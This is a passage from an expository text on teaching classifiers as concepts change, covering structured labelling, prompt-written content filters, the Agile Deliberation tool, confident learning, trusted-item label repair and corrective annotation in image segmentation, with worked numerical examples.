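However good the model is, people still have to decide what the concept covers. A language model may detect that a commenter is using a slur about themselves, but the website's operators have to decide whether to allow it. Two websites could use the same model and reasonably make opposite decisions. Someone has to teach the model each website's decision through labels, a sub-concept such as "refers to the writer's own group", or a written definition.

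## Teaching a concept that is still changing

People often change their minds about what a concept covers while reading examples, although most of the theory assumes that the concept stays the same. Their early labels then contradict their later ones. A teacher who has sorted the examples into sub-concepts can update the old labels in one step. Some recent tools show people cases they haven't considered, to help them settle the concept sooner. This can make teaching easier, but it may also influence what they end up teaching.

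### What a change of mind does to the training set

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues named this problem *concept evolution* in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). In the earlier gardening example, it happens when the teacher decides that botanical gardens no longer count.

Suppose the teacher has labelled 3,000 pages by then, 800 of them positive, including 150 about botanical gardens. The teacher labels the next 100 botanical garden pages negative and leaves the old labels alone. If a learner with a strict version space can't tell the earlier botanical garden pages from the later ones, no rule fits all the labels and the version space is empty. If it can tell them apart, it may learn an accidental difference between them. For example, if the earlier pages were mostly about British gardens and the later ones mostly about American gardens, it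 could learn that only British botanical gardens count as gardening.

A learner more tolerant of conflicting labels might give a new botanical garden page a 60% chance of being about gardening, based on 150 positive and 100 negative labels. Uncertainty sampling would keep selecting such pages for labeling, even though the teacher has already decided how to label them. The teacher would have to add 51 negative labels before the negatives outnumbered the old positives.

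The old labels also distort test scores. Suppose a test set of 1,000 pages includes 40 about botanical gardens, all labelled positive before the change. A classifier that follows the new concept perfectly scores 96%, while one that follows the old concept scores 100%, so a team that trusted the scores would choose the outdated classifier.

### Relabelling pages or flipping a sub-concept

The direct solution is to go back and relabel. Only positive pages can be affected, so the teacher has to check 800 pages to find the 150. At five seconds a page, this takes about 67 minutes, and the teacher has to do it again the next time they change their mind.

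If the teacher has taught "botanical garden" as a separate sub-concept, one edit is enough. The concept starts as

$$\text{gardening} = \text{growing plants} \;\text{ or }\; \text{botanical garden}$$

and becomes

$$\text{gardening} = \text{growing plants} \;\text{ and not }\; \text{botanical garden}$$

The edit updates the old labels and also makes the teacher decide how to label overlapping cases. For example, a botanical garden's page on pruning roses is negative under the new rule, but it would have stayed positive if the teacher had only deleted "or botanical garden".

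The edit is only as accurate as the sub-concept's classifier. If the classifier recognises 90% of botanical garden pages, 135 of the 150 get the new label and 15 keep the old one. The teacher must also have already grouped the right pages into a sub-concept. A teacher who decides that botanical gardens count only if they offer courses in plant care can't make that change with a sub-concept that covers all botanical gardens.

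### Structured labelling

Kulesza and colleagues designed *structured labelling* to let people make such changes without planning all the sub-concepts first. In an ordinary labelling tool, a person puts each item into a fixed category, such as "cat" or "not cat". With structured labelling, as Amershi explains in the talk *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016), people can also make named groups within each category, such as "lions" or "cat posters". They can move, merge or split the groups at any time. Someone who changes their mind about lions can move the whole group, and the names help them recall how they handled similar items before.

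An assisted version also recommends a group for the next item and shows similar items. A patent, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, describes measuring similarity by the words items share, weighting rare words more heavily. It also describes suggesting a name for a group from search terms associated with its items.

To find out how common concept evolution is, the researchers had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, the experts labeled 81.7% of the pages the same way both times and changed their labels on about 37 pages. For six of the nine, significantly more labels changed in one direction than the other. Carelessness alone doesn't easily explain this imbalance, because someone who makes random slips at the same rate in both sessions should change about as many pages from yes to no as from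 no to yes. But the imbalance doesn't show whether the experts deliberately changed their minds or forgot where they had drawn the line.

People revised significantly more of their labels with structured labelling than with ordinary labelling. They also labelled more consistently and preferred the structured tool. They may have become more consistent by updating old labels to match a new definition of the concept. Consistency doesn't show that the definition was good, since people can apply a poor one consistently.

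Grouping also takes time. If choosing a group adds two seconds to each of the 3,000 gardening labels, the total is 100 minutes, more than the 67 minutes needed to check the positive pages once. On these assumptions, grouping saves time only if the teacher changes their mind at least twice. Grouping may still be worthwhile for a single change, because a teacher without groups might not notice that the old labels are out of date.

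People also use simpler ways to go back. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with CueFlik, a tool for training image classifiers. People did more in the same amount of time and produced better final models when they used a version that let them undo actions, remove labels and return to earlier models. One participant compared working without these features to typing on a keyboard with no backspace key.

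When outside workers do the labelling, the person whose concept is changing may not see the cases that would change it. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, point out that comprehensive guidelines are often too hard to write, even for concepts that seem simple. Workers then fill the gaps in different ways. Screening out careless workers doesn't help, because careful workers can also disagree about what the guidelines leave open.

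### Labels, rules and written prompts

People can also describe a concept to a language model in a *prompt*, an instruction in ordinary language, and edit the description when they change their minds. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compares writing prompts with labelling examples and writing rules.

They asked 37 people with no programming experience to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each person first labelled 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers a personal test set. They then had 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order, to build a filter that matched their preferences:

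- In the label tool, they labelled comments that the system picked by uncertainty sampling. A simple statistical classifier learned from the labels.
- In the rule tool, they listed phrases that a comment must or must not contain. For example, a rule could remove comments that combined a personal attack with a mention of politics, except those about gun rights. The tool suggested similar phrases and spelling variants.
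- In the prompt tool, they described the comments they wanted to remove and could add examples. GPT-4 applied each description and the tool showed which one had removed a comment.

Prompts generally produced better filters sooner than labelling or rules did, mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments. Precision was similar for all three. To get started, though, people found labelling easiest when they could recognise what they disliked but couldn't define it. Rules were easiest for specific topics or events, and prompts for preferences that were general and fairly clear.

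People had trouble improving their filters with any of the tools. With prompts, precision and recall often stopped rising within the first five minutes. To improve their filters further, people pasted misclassified comments into their prompts as examples or wrote prompts that resembled rules. A description seems to convey the main idea quickly, but people still needed individual cases to explain the exceptions.

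The two tools used different learners, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teaching method. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about insults and politics, whereas the label tool trained a much simpler classifier on top of a pretrained text model. The label tool also chose which comments people labelled, so the study compared prompts with active learning, not with selective labelling. The 15 minutes excluded time spent waiting for the computer, so teaching would take longer in everyday use.

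The test set also relied on the concept staying the same. People labelled it before using any of the tools, and the researchers told them to revise earlier labels if their criteria changed. This gave all three filters the same target. However, if someone changed their mind while writing a prompt, the study counted the improved filter as wrong wherever it differed from the old labels.

### Growing the test set along with the prompt

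Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, argue that the test set should change together with the prompt. A fixed test set made sense when retraining a model was slow and expensive, but people can now rewrite a prompt in seconds. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners, who described an endless cycle of finding new failures and patching the prompt. One had spent two months only adjusting prompts. The practitioners' collections of test cases were often informal.

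In the system that Lee and Kahng built, a person starts with a policy and a prompt, and the two develop in a loop:

1. The system generates possible user inputs, including some that the prompt probably doesn't settle, and shows how the model responds.
2. The person marks a bad response and writes a short reason.
3. The system generates similar cases for the person to label quickly, which tests whether the reason applies more widely.
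4. The person revises the prompt and compares the model's responses before and after. A language model guided by the person's labels helps judge them.
5. All the labelled cases stay in the test set for later revisions.

In a controlled study, 16 people used either this system or a simpler one. The full system led to more detailed prompts, with explicit boundaries and examples, and to larger test sets. It also produced more consistent changes in the model's behaviour, and people were more satisfied with it.

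Keeping every case protects against a common problem with prompts, where fixing one mistake causes another. But a stored case can preserve an opinion that the person no longer holds. Suppose a community moderator rejects a slang term in March and decides in June to allow it. The revised prompt will then fail the March cases, even though it does what the moderator now wants. Somebody has to decide whether the prompt or the case is out of date each time a case fails. The written reasons should make this easier, because the moderator can see why they rejected the term.

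These test sets can't replace the separate random sample described earlier, because the system looks for difficult cases and the person then changes the prompt to handle them.

### How Agile Deliberation works

Writing a good prompt and testing it both require the person to think of difficult cases. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Google that searches a collection of images for these cases. The tool produces a written definition that people can read and that a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, uses to classify images.

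The researchers based the tool on 20 definitions written by professional content moderators and on interviews with five experts. The moderators usually started by splitting a concept into simpler parts and listing what belonged and what didn't. They then looked for images that their definition left unclear. For example, one definition of "beautiful images" included city parks and excluded factories, which left it unclear whether a former industrial site that had become a park should count. The experts said finding such images was slow. Similarity search returned pictures that looked alike but weren't borderline, and the search terms suggested by language models didn't account for how messy real images are.

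In the first stage of the tool, called *scoping*, the user gives a concept such as "healthy food". A language model proposes sub-concepts that might belong to it, such as fresh fruit, and others that might not, such as fried fast food. The user looks at sample images for each sub-concept and decides whether to include, exclude or ignore it. These decisions make up the initial definition.

The second stage repeats the following steps:

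1. A language model writes search queries for images near the edge of the definition, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise dressings. Each query fetches about 50 to 100 images. The system removes near-copies and groups the rest by visual similarity.
2. The system picks a group and has a model summarise, in a sentence each, what makes some of its images ambiguous. It then selects images with similar summaries, so that the whole batch raises one question, such as how much creamy sauce a healthy dish can have.
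3. The user labels the images. Where a label differs from the model's prediction, the user can explain why, for example that a light drizzle of cream would be acceptable.
4. A language model writes several revised definitions that take the comments into account. The system keeps the one that best fits all the user's labels so far, and the user can edit it by hand.

To choose a group in the second step, the system uses a formula that balances groups that have been useful against groups it has rarely shown:

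$$m_t = \arg\max_m \left[\hat\mu_t(m) + \beta_t\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_t(m)}}\right]$$

Here $\hat\mu_t(m)$ is how useful group *m* has been on average, measured for example by the share of the model's mistakes the user corrected. *n* is how many times the system has shown the group, *t* is the current round and β controls how much the system explores. Suppose β is 1 and *t* is 6. The system has shown creamy salads four times, with an average usefulness of 0.5, and fruit juices once, with a usefulness of 0.2. Creamy salads score 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 and fruit juices score 0.2 + 1.34 = 1.54, so the system shows fruit juices next.

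The rule for choosing a definition in the fourth step is

$$d_{t+1} = \arg\max_{d' \in C_t} F_1(f_{d'}, L_t)$$

where $C_t$ is the set of revised definitions, $f_{d'}$ is the classifier that uses definition *d′*, and $L_t$ contains every label the user has given. This prevents a revision from quietly undoing earlier decisions. But the rule gives old labels the same weight as new ones, which is a weakness in a tool for concepts that change.

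Suppose a user accepts six creamy salads as healthy in an early round, then becomes stricter and rejects six other creamy salads. One revised definition excludes all creamy salads, while another, based on a narrow reading of the user's comments, still accepts them. Both classify 40 other images correctly, half of which are healthy. The definition that accepts creamy salads has an F1 of 0.90 and the one that excludes them 0.87, so the system keeps the outdated one. The user would have to reject eight creamy salads in total, two more than they had accepted, before the system chose the new definition. Editing the definition by hand or removing the six old labels would solve the problem sooner.

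### Why the tool doesn't use the model's probabilities

An ordinary active learner would look for borderline images by choosing those with a predicted probability near 50%. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues reject this method for two reasons. First, a vision-language model's probabilities are often badly *calibrated*, meaning that they don't match how often the model is right, so the model may be very confident about an image that people find ambiguous. Second, the classifier is only a prompt given to a general model, which reasons in words before giving a decision, so there is no clear numerical boundary from which to measure an image's distance.

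A third reason is that uncertainty sampling finds cases the model can't classify confidently, while the tool is meant to find cases the user hasn't decided. A model may be uncertain about a blurred photograph of an apple, although the user has no doubt that apples are healthy. It may also confidently classify a salad covered in cream as healthy when the user has never considered such a salad. Only a question about the salad would help the user define the concept.

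This is a good argument, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the researchers evaluated the whole tool and didn't compare its way of choosing images with uncertainty sampling. Their method also relies on models' judgement. A language model writes the queries and a vision-language model describes what is ambiguous, but neither can reliably predict what a particular user will find difficult. The user's labels and comments show which questions were useful, but only after the system has asked them.

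### What nine people achieved

Nine people without professional moderation experience, all recruited within the researchers' organisation, each took part in two sessions of about 90 minutes, one using Agile Deliberation and one working manually. In the manual sessions, they searched for images and edited the definition themselves, and could consult a definition that another system had expanded automatically. They spent about 45 minutes on the definition and then labelled 200 test images.

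Each person worked on a different concept in each session, because they would already have a clear idea of a concept they had defined before. The two concepts were healthy food and "paid to play", which covers clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. The table shows each classifier's F1 score, measured against the person's own test labels. The untaught model had only the initial description of the concept.

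| Concept | How people worked | Untaught model | Automatically expanded definition | Person's final definition | Gain over the untaught model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 11 points |
| Paid to play | Manually | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 8 points |
| Healthy food | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10 points |
| Healthy food | Manually | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | −3 points |

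The groups in each pair of rows are not directly comparable because they contained different people, who had different ideas of the same concept, and each row had only four or five people on average. The difference is obvious for healthy food, where the untaught model already agreed well with the people who worked manually, so they had much less room for improvement. Comparing gains instead of final scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The three-point difference on paid to play is also small for groups of this size.

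Most of the gains came from making an overly broad classifier stricter. With Agile Deliberation, precision on "paid to play" rose from 35% to 57%, while recall fell from 80% to 63%. A platform that mainly wants to catch harmful images might not consider this an improvement, even though F1 went up.

Agile Deliberation also lost its advantage on "paid to play" when the researchers gave the finished definitions to two other models. On the smaller model, the manual definitions gained 15 points and Agile Deliberation's gained 6. On the larger one, the gains were 12 and 10 points. For "healthy food", Agile Deliberation stayed ahead on both models. The tool had picked its definitions by testing them on one model, so some of its advantage may come from wording that suits that model.

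The evidence on people's experience is a little stronger, because each person tried both methods. All nine preferred Agile Deliberation and reported significantly less effort and less stress with it. They rated the two methods about equally easy for creating a comprehensive definition. In the manual sessions, people tried an average of 7.3 searches and often kept to one kind of ambiguity. One person, for example, repeatedly looked for healthy food served with fried food. With Agile Deliberation, people considered a wider range of questions, such as whether a dish counts while it is still being prepared.

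### Who is choosing

Agile Deliberation doesn't fit neatly into either selective labelling or active learning. The system picks the images, as in active learning, but the person decides what the concept includes and can rewrite the definition directly. Active learning also assumes that the person already knows the answer to each question, whereas someone using Agile Deliberation may work out the answer only because the system asked.

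This is a sensible division of work, given what the earlier experiments found. People who choose all the examples often miss whole kinds of case, while a program can search a hundred million images. Only the person can decide whether a creamy salad counts as healthy for their purposes. But the system also drafts the sub-concepts, describes what is ambiguous about the images and writes the revised definitions, so the person mostly chooses among options that a model has prepared.

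### Whether suggestions shape the concept

These options could change the concept they are meant to bring out. Amershi and colleagues describe a related effect in Wekinator, a tool for making musical instruments that respond to gestures. Students trained the tool by pairing gestures with sounds, and some changed their goals to match what it could learn. They may simply have settled for what worked. By contrast, a professional cellist who used it to recognise bowing gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought.

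Agile Deliberation could influence people in similar ways. A user who sees sub-concepts about sugar and portion size may define healthy food in those terms and never consider how the food was grown. The interface also shows the model's prediction and reasoning next to the user's label and asks for an explanation only if the user disagrees with the model, so agreeing takes less work. This could cause anchoring, as with the explanations in active learning. Constant questions can also make people lose track of what they are teaching, as some people reported in the robot experiment by Cakmak and colleagues.

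A higher F1 can't rule this out. People labelled the test images after using the tool, so the score would rise if either the definition had moved closer to their concept or their concept had shifted towards what the model could recognise. The study of YouTube comments avoided this problem by collecting the test labels first, but it then counted any later change of mind as an error.

The untaught model's published average precision and recall allow a rough comparison of how many images each group labelled positive, if the model flagged the same test images in both groups. They suggest that people who used Agile Deliberation labelled only about 40% as many images "healthy food" as people who worked manually. The tool may have made them stricter by showing them many doubtful cases, or they may have been stricter to begin with. For paid to play, the same calculation gives about a quarter more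 positive labels in the Agile Deliberation group. With so few people, neither difference shows that the tool shifted anyone's concept.

A better test would have people label the same random images before and after using the tool. Some would see its suggestions, while others would spend the same time on images chosen at random. If the first group's labels moved further towards the untaught model's predictions, the suggestions would be the likely cause. Researchers could also give people different sets of suggested sub-concepts and check whether their final definitions differed in the same way.

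A tool's influence on a person's concept is not always harmful. Felix, Dasgupta and Bertini (2018) note in *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* that analysts often begin with only a loose idea of their categories and refine it as they read. These analysts have no finished concept for a tool to distort, and they need to see examples to form one. Even a random sample would influence them, since common cases would dominate it. A tool could reduce its influence by asking people to label some images and write down their reasons before it suggests any sub-concepts. People could later compare their first ideas with the final definition and decide whether they still agree with each change.

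## Correcting labels compared with choosing examples

Label correction fixes answers that were wrong from the start, whereas a teacher who changes a concept has to update labels that were right when they were given. In *dataset repair*, a reviewer looks for wrong labels in an existing training set and changes or removes them, without adding new items. In *output correction*, a person marks mistakes in a model's output, and the model retrains on those marks. Output correction is closer to selective labelling because the person decides which mistakes to mark, although the system usually decides what to show.

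### Finding wrong labels from a model's predictions

Nobody can recheck a million labels by hand, so repair usually starts with a program that picks out suspicious ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that compares each label with the predictions of a model that never saw that label:

1. Use cross-validation, with the data split into four parts, to get a set of predicted probabilities for every item.
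2. For each class, take the items labelled with it and average the probability the model gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Estimate that an item really belongs to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches more than one threshold, pick the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave the item out of the count.
4. Count the items for each pair of given and estimated labels, and scale the counts so that each row adds up to the number of items that really carry that label.
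5. Remove the items whose two labels differ, give extra weight to classes that lost many items, and retrain.

In symbols, the threshold for class *j* is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j \mid x)$$

where $X_j$ is the set of items labelled *j* and $\hat p(j \mid x)$ is the predicted probability that item *x* belongs to that class.

The thresholds matter when one class is rare. Suppose a hate speech filter gives comments labelled hateful an average 40% chance of being hateful, and comments labelled acceptable an average 90% chance of being acceptable. The method uses these averages as thresholds. If the filter gives a comment labelled acceptable a 45% chance of being hateful, the method flags the label because 45% is above 40%, even though the filter's best guess agrees with the label. The method doesn't flag a comment labelled hateful that the filter gives an 80% chance of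 being acceptable, because 80% is below the 90% threshold, even though the filter's best guess contradicts the label.

For 1,000 comments, the counts might look like this, with the scaled numbers in brackets.

| Given label | Estimated hateful | Estimated acceptable | Comments counted | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 120 (160) | 30 (40) | 150 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 32 (40) | 608 (760) | 640 | 800 |

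The method flags 30 + 32 = 62 specific comments, and estimates that there are 80 wrong labels in total.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The two main conditions are that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true class, and that no prediction is far enough off to fall on the wrong side of its threshold. Under the first condition, people can mislabel leopards as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but no leopard can be harder to recognise than another.

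They tested the method on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, after switching some labels at random. With 20% of labels wrong, removing the flagged images raised the final model's accuracy from 78% to 91%. With 40% wrong, accuracy rose from 60% to 87%. At the 20% level, the method found 86% of the wrong labels, but a third of the labels it flagged were correct. The researchers had created these errors in the way the method assumes errors arise, so real mistakes may be harder to find. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, the errors confident learning picked out did not match well with those people recognised.

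The results on real errors were more modest. Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 flagged labels by hand in ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found some kind of problem with 58% of them. The problems included wrong labels, images that showed several objects, and classes that overlapped. Removing flagged images made the training set up to 10% smaller and still improved accuracy slightly.

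### Finding wrong labels from a few trusted items

Confident learning has trouble with mistakes that follow a consistent pattern, because the model learns the pattern and then agrees with the wrong labels. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, bring in outside information. An expert carefully verifies a few *trusted items*, too few to train a good model. The method then looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make the learner get the trusted items right:

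$$\min_{Y'} \; \text{distance}(Y', Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f = A(X, Y'), \quad f(\tilde X) = \tilde Y, \quad f(X) = Y'$$

*X* and *Y* are the training items and their labels, *Y′* is the changed set of labels, and *A* is the learning algorithm, which produces the model *f*. The trusted items and their labels are $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. The last condition requires the model to agree with the changed labels as well. Trying every combination of changes would take too long, so the method lets labels change by degrees and penalizes each change. It starts with a high penalty and keeps halving it until it has flagged about as many items as the expert is willing to check.

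In an invented example, past employers rejected well-educated applicants from one family background. Two applicants with trusted labels show that education alone should decide. A model trained on only those two would be poor, but they are enough for the method to flag the biased rejections. In another test, Zhang and colleagues took 100 points along a wave and turned one of its peaks upside down, which gave 24 points the wrong value. With three trusted points near one side of that peak, the method flagged wrong values all the way across it, while two simpler methods flagged only those close to the trusted points.

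The researchers also trained on 400 images of digits, 133 of which had wrong labels from a network that had seen only blurred copies. With 160 trusted images, the method suggested the right label for more than half of the 133 within its first 200 flags. It also did better than the alternatives on loan and income records, but in those tests a label counted as wrong if it disagreed with a classifier trained on older or male applicants. These results therefore depend on accepting that classifier's labels as correct.

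The choice of trusted items matters as much as the choice of examples in teaching. In the hiring example, two other correctly judged applicants would not have revealed the bias. The method was also slow and handled training sets of only thousands of items. Today's models would probably raise fewer false alarms than the ones in these experiments, but a model trained on consistently wrong labels would still learn to reproduce them.

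### Correcting a model's outputs

Much of the evidence on output correction comes from segmentation, where the person outlines or paints over the parts of an image the model got wrong. *RootPainter* (Smith, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for measuring things like plant roots in photographs of soil. The user first paints some clear examples of root and soil. Once the model's predictions start to resemble roots, the user switches to *corrective annotation*, painting over only the model's mistakes while it continues to train.

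Smith and colleagues expected corrective annotation to produce a more accurate model than spending the same time labelling every pixel. Two of the researchers tried both methods on three sets of images, spending at most two hours on each model. Each model was judged by how closely its measurements of new images matched measurements made by hand. Sporring gives the average R², the share of the variation in the manual measurements that the model accounted for, as 0.80 with corrective annotation and 0.75 with full annotation. The difference was not significant, but with only six pairs of models, the study could easily have missed a real advantage. The corrective session also always came first, so practice may have helped the full annotation.

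A larger difference appears in Pachitariu and Stringer (2022), in *Cellpose 2.0*, who describe a tool for outlining cells under a microscope. The user runs a pretrained model on one image, fixes its mistakes and retrains it, then moves on to the next image. On one type of tissue, the annotator had to add 82 outlines to the first image and 32 to the second. Sporring gives the totals for two types of image:

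| How the annotator worked | First type: outlines drawn | Second type: outlines drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining every cell by hand | 663 | 897 |
| Correcting a model trained from scratch | 370 | 528 |
| Correcting a pretrained model | 167 | 158 |

Correction alone saved 293 and 369 outlines, and starting from a pretrained model saved another 203 and 370. Pretraining accounts for about 40% of the total reduction in the first case and half in the second. One annotator did all the work, and the figures count outlines rather than time, so they leave out the time spent inspecting outlines that were already right. Cellpose has also changed since then, and *CSRefiner* describes a new architecture in version 4.0 that is better suited to dense groups of cells.

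Studies from 2025 and 2026 that Sporring reviews measure time more directly. In one by Shaeri and colleagues, 12 people took 24 seconds per image to correct a model through a new interface, compared with 54 seconds for refining it with clicks and 95 for labelling pixels. But the interface, the way the model learned and the way it spread corrections to similar images all changed at once. In XpertLoop, correcting a trained model's outlines saved up to 90% of the time for kidneys and 48% for tumours, with one annotator on each task. The estimated saving for tumours was $5.63 per scan, but the uncertainty range included a loss. These figures leave out the work of training the model.

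Dendukuri and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of labelling surgical videos. Two annotators needed 6.3 minutes per video by hand, 3.6 minutes when they corrected a model that kept retraining, and 1.6 minutes with help from SAM2, a general pretrained model. The fastest way to finish a set of labels may therefore not involve teaching a model.

### Fixing the current output or improving later ones

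A correction can improve the output on the screen, the model's later outputs, or both. If a moderator changes a comment's label from "acceptable" to "hateful", that label is fixed, but the filter will repeat the mistake unless it also learns from the correction. Some segmentation tools use a person's clicks to redraw the current outline without changing the model. BIFSeg, a system for medical scans, does retrain its model, but only to fit the current scan. Sporring points out that even changing a model's parameters therefore doesn't prove that it will do better on the next image.

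A tool can also produce more accurate labels but a less accurate model. In a 2025 study by Archit and colleagues, five people outlined small clusters of cells with two tools, both at 0.7 seconds per object. The outlines they finished with Cellpose were slightly more accurate (0.76 compared with 0.72 on the study's measure), but on new images the model from the other tool scored 0.51 and Cellpose's scored 0.42. The study was too small to prove that the ranking reverses.

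Sporring separates what a correction reveals from what the learner does with it. If error is measured in bits, the average improvement from one correction is

$$\text{improvement} = I + a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}}$$

Here *I* is the information the correction gives about the labels of other items, and *a* is how much worse the learner does than an ideal learner with the same records. Suppose *I* is 0.3 bits, but retraining on the correction makes the learner forget something else, so *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 bits. The improvement is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.1 bits, so the learner gets worse even though the correction was right.

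The learning algorithm can matter as much as the corrections. Ten people used Crayons, an early image-classification tool, to train a skin detector with two algorithms. One retrained faster, but the other generalised better from the same strokes. People took 10 to 11 minutes to reach the target with the first algorithm and three to four minutes with the second.

Correcting a model's labels also doesn't save time right away. A doctor used a three-dimensional version of RootPainter to outline 933 hearts. The last ten took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand, but the early cases took longer than manual outlining. For someone with only a few scans, teaching the model might have taken more time than it saved.

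### Two failures on the interval task

Correcting labels doesn't help when the training set lacks the examples the learner needs, as the interval task shows. Suppose the true interval runs from 0.30 to 0.40, and the training set contains 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, all labelled negative. All five labels are right, so a reviewer would have nothing to correct. But the examples don't determine which gap contains the interval, or whether any item is positive. Confident learning can't help either, because it needs at least one example of every class to set its thresholds.

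A teacher can solve the problem by labelling 0.35 as positive. The interval must then contain 0.35 and lie between 0.2 and 0.5. Two binary searches of nine questions each are enough to find both ends with a total error of at most 0.001.

Using 0.35 as a trusted item instead could make things worse. A learner that draws smooth boundaries might predict it correctly only if the labels at 0.2 and 0.5 changed, so the method would flag two correct labels. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can happen when trusted items lie in a region that the training data barely covers. They add that if an expert checks the flagged labels and finds them all correct, the problem is probably something else, such as poor coverage or an unsuitable learner. In this example, the simplest fix is to add the trusted item to the training set.

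Now suppose the teacher finds 0.35 but marks it negative by mistake. A strict version space drops every interval that contains 0.35, including the true one. If the teacher then correctly labels 0.31 as positive, the learner chooses an interval that ends before 0.35 and misses at least half of the true one. If the teacher also labels 0.38 as positive, no interval fits all three labels and the version space is empty. Correcting the wrong label restores the true interval, which no number of additional correctly labeled examples can do.

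A learner that allows for some wrong labels can recover from one without anyone correcting it. Suppose it assumes that 5% of labels are wrong, independently of each other, and initially treats the true interval and a rival from 0.30 to 0.34 as equally likely. The wrong label at 0.35 makes the rival 19 times as likely as the true interval. A correct positive label at 0.38 makes the two equally likely again, and another at 0.36 makes the true interval 19 times as likely. Two well-chosen examples can therefore outweigh an occasional mistake. But if a labeller has made the same mistake 50 times, it takes more than 50 correct labels to outweigh them, and correcting the 50 is likely to be easier.

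A team can look for both problems by comparing the model's mistakes with the training set. If a filter misses a certain insult and the training set contains that insult with the label "acceptable", the labels need correcting. If the insult isn't in the training set, somebody has to find examples of it.

### When a label is disputed

A label that contradicts the rest of the data may be a mistake or a decision to move the boundary. Suppose a moderator labels 400 comments containing a slur as hateful, then labels ten more as acceptable because the writers use the word about themselves. If the model hasn't learned this exception, it may give each of the ten a 95% chance of being hateful. Confident learning would then flag all ten as errors and remove them, so the model would never learn the exception.

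Some of the labels Northcutt and colleagues flagged were of this ambiguous kind. The largest group in ImageNet was 645 images labelled "projectile" that the method assigned to "missile". A missile is a projectile, so these labels are not false, and the problem is that the two classes overlap. In a set of product reviews with star ratings, the method mistook several sarcastic one-star reviews for five-star ones. One of them, which the customer had rated correctly, read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b."

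Whole datasets can differ in this way. Pachitariu and Stringer found that the annotators of one collection of cell images had left out any nucleus without a visible cell body around it, while the annotators of another had always outlined such nuclei. They regard these differences as equally valid styles, not mistakes. In their own experiment, the model's remaining errors became more a matter of opinion as training continued, and the annotator kept correcting them to give the model one consistent style. A repair program that assumes each cell has a single true label would treat one of the two styles as noise.

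A disputed label can reasonably be treated as noise if the concept is settled and the labeller withdraws the label on a second look. If the labeller can't be asked, agreement among several independent labellers is the next best evidence. The label is more likely to mark a new boundary if the person responsible for the concept stands by it, can say what sets the item apart and would label similar items the same way. A moderator could check this by looking at five more comments in which people use the slur about themselves.

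A consistent pattern doesn't prove that a label reflects a legitimate boundary. An outside labeler who misread the guidelines will make the same mistake on every similar comment and may defend it when asked. The employers in the hiring example were also consistent. Their rejections are correct labels if the model is meant to predict what those employers would do, but not if it is meant to judge applicants on education. Someone with authority over the concept has to decide which model the team is building.

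If nobody can yet decide how to label an item, the safest choice is to keep it out of training without deleting it. Wrongly discarding one of 400 ordinary examples does little harm, but discarding the only ten examples of an exception leaves the model nothing to learn that exception from. A person should therefore check flagged labels on rare kinds of item before a program removes them.

Once a teacher has decided to change a concept, a repair method can help update the old labels. For example, a teacher who has excluded botanical gardens from "gardening" could label a few such pages under the new rule and use them as trusted items. The method of Zhang and colleagues would then search for old labels that conflict with these items. It would treat those labels as errors, although they were right under the old concept.

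### What an uncorrected item means

Tools for output correction record what people change, but people don't necessarily approve of everything they leave unchanged. Sporring notes that a person may have overlooked a mistake, found the case ambiguous, put it off until later or run out of time. *Automated seminal root angle measurement with corrective annotation* describes a team that corrected a root model for three hours and then saved the last image even if they had fixed only some of its errors.

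The share of items that people correct can't settle the question. If people mark only real errors, then

$$P(\text{corrected}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{corrected} \mid \text{error})$$

Suppose a moderator sees 1,000 of a filter's decisions and corrects 50. The log would look the same whether the filter made 50 mistakes and the moderator caught them all, made 100 and the moderator caught half, or made 500 and the moderator caught a tenth.

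This affects any accuracy score that a tool calculates from corrections. *New interactive machine learning tool for marine image analysis* notes that RootPainter can report precision, recall and accuracy during training without separate manual annotations. Such scores are reliable only if the user has fixed every error. In the example above, the accuracy calculated from the log is 95%, but the true figure is 90% if the moderator missed half of the mistakes. The score also rises if the moderator gets tired and corrects fewer mistakes.

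The parts of an image that an annotator leaves unchanged can also become training data. Cellpose learns from images the annotator has finished correcting, so a cell the annotator missed counts as background, and the model learns to miss similar cells. RootPainter learns only from the sparse marks a person makes and treats the rest of the image as unknown. This avoids training the model on its own mistakes, but it also discards predictions that the person checked and left unmarked because they were right.

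A learner could instead treat the lack of a correction as weak evidence that a decision is right. Suppose the filter makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and the moderator corrects half of them. Then 900 of the 950 uncorrected decisions are right, which is about 95%, compared with 90% of all decisions. If the moderator corrected 95% of the mistakes, more than 99% of the uncorrected decisions would be right.

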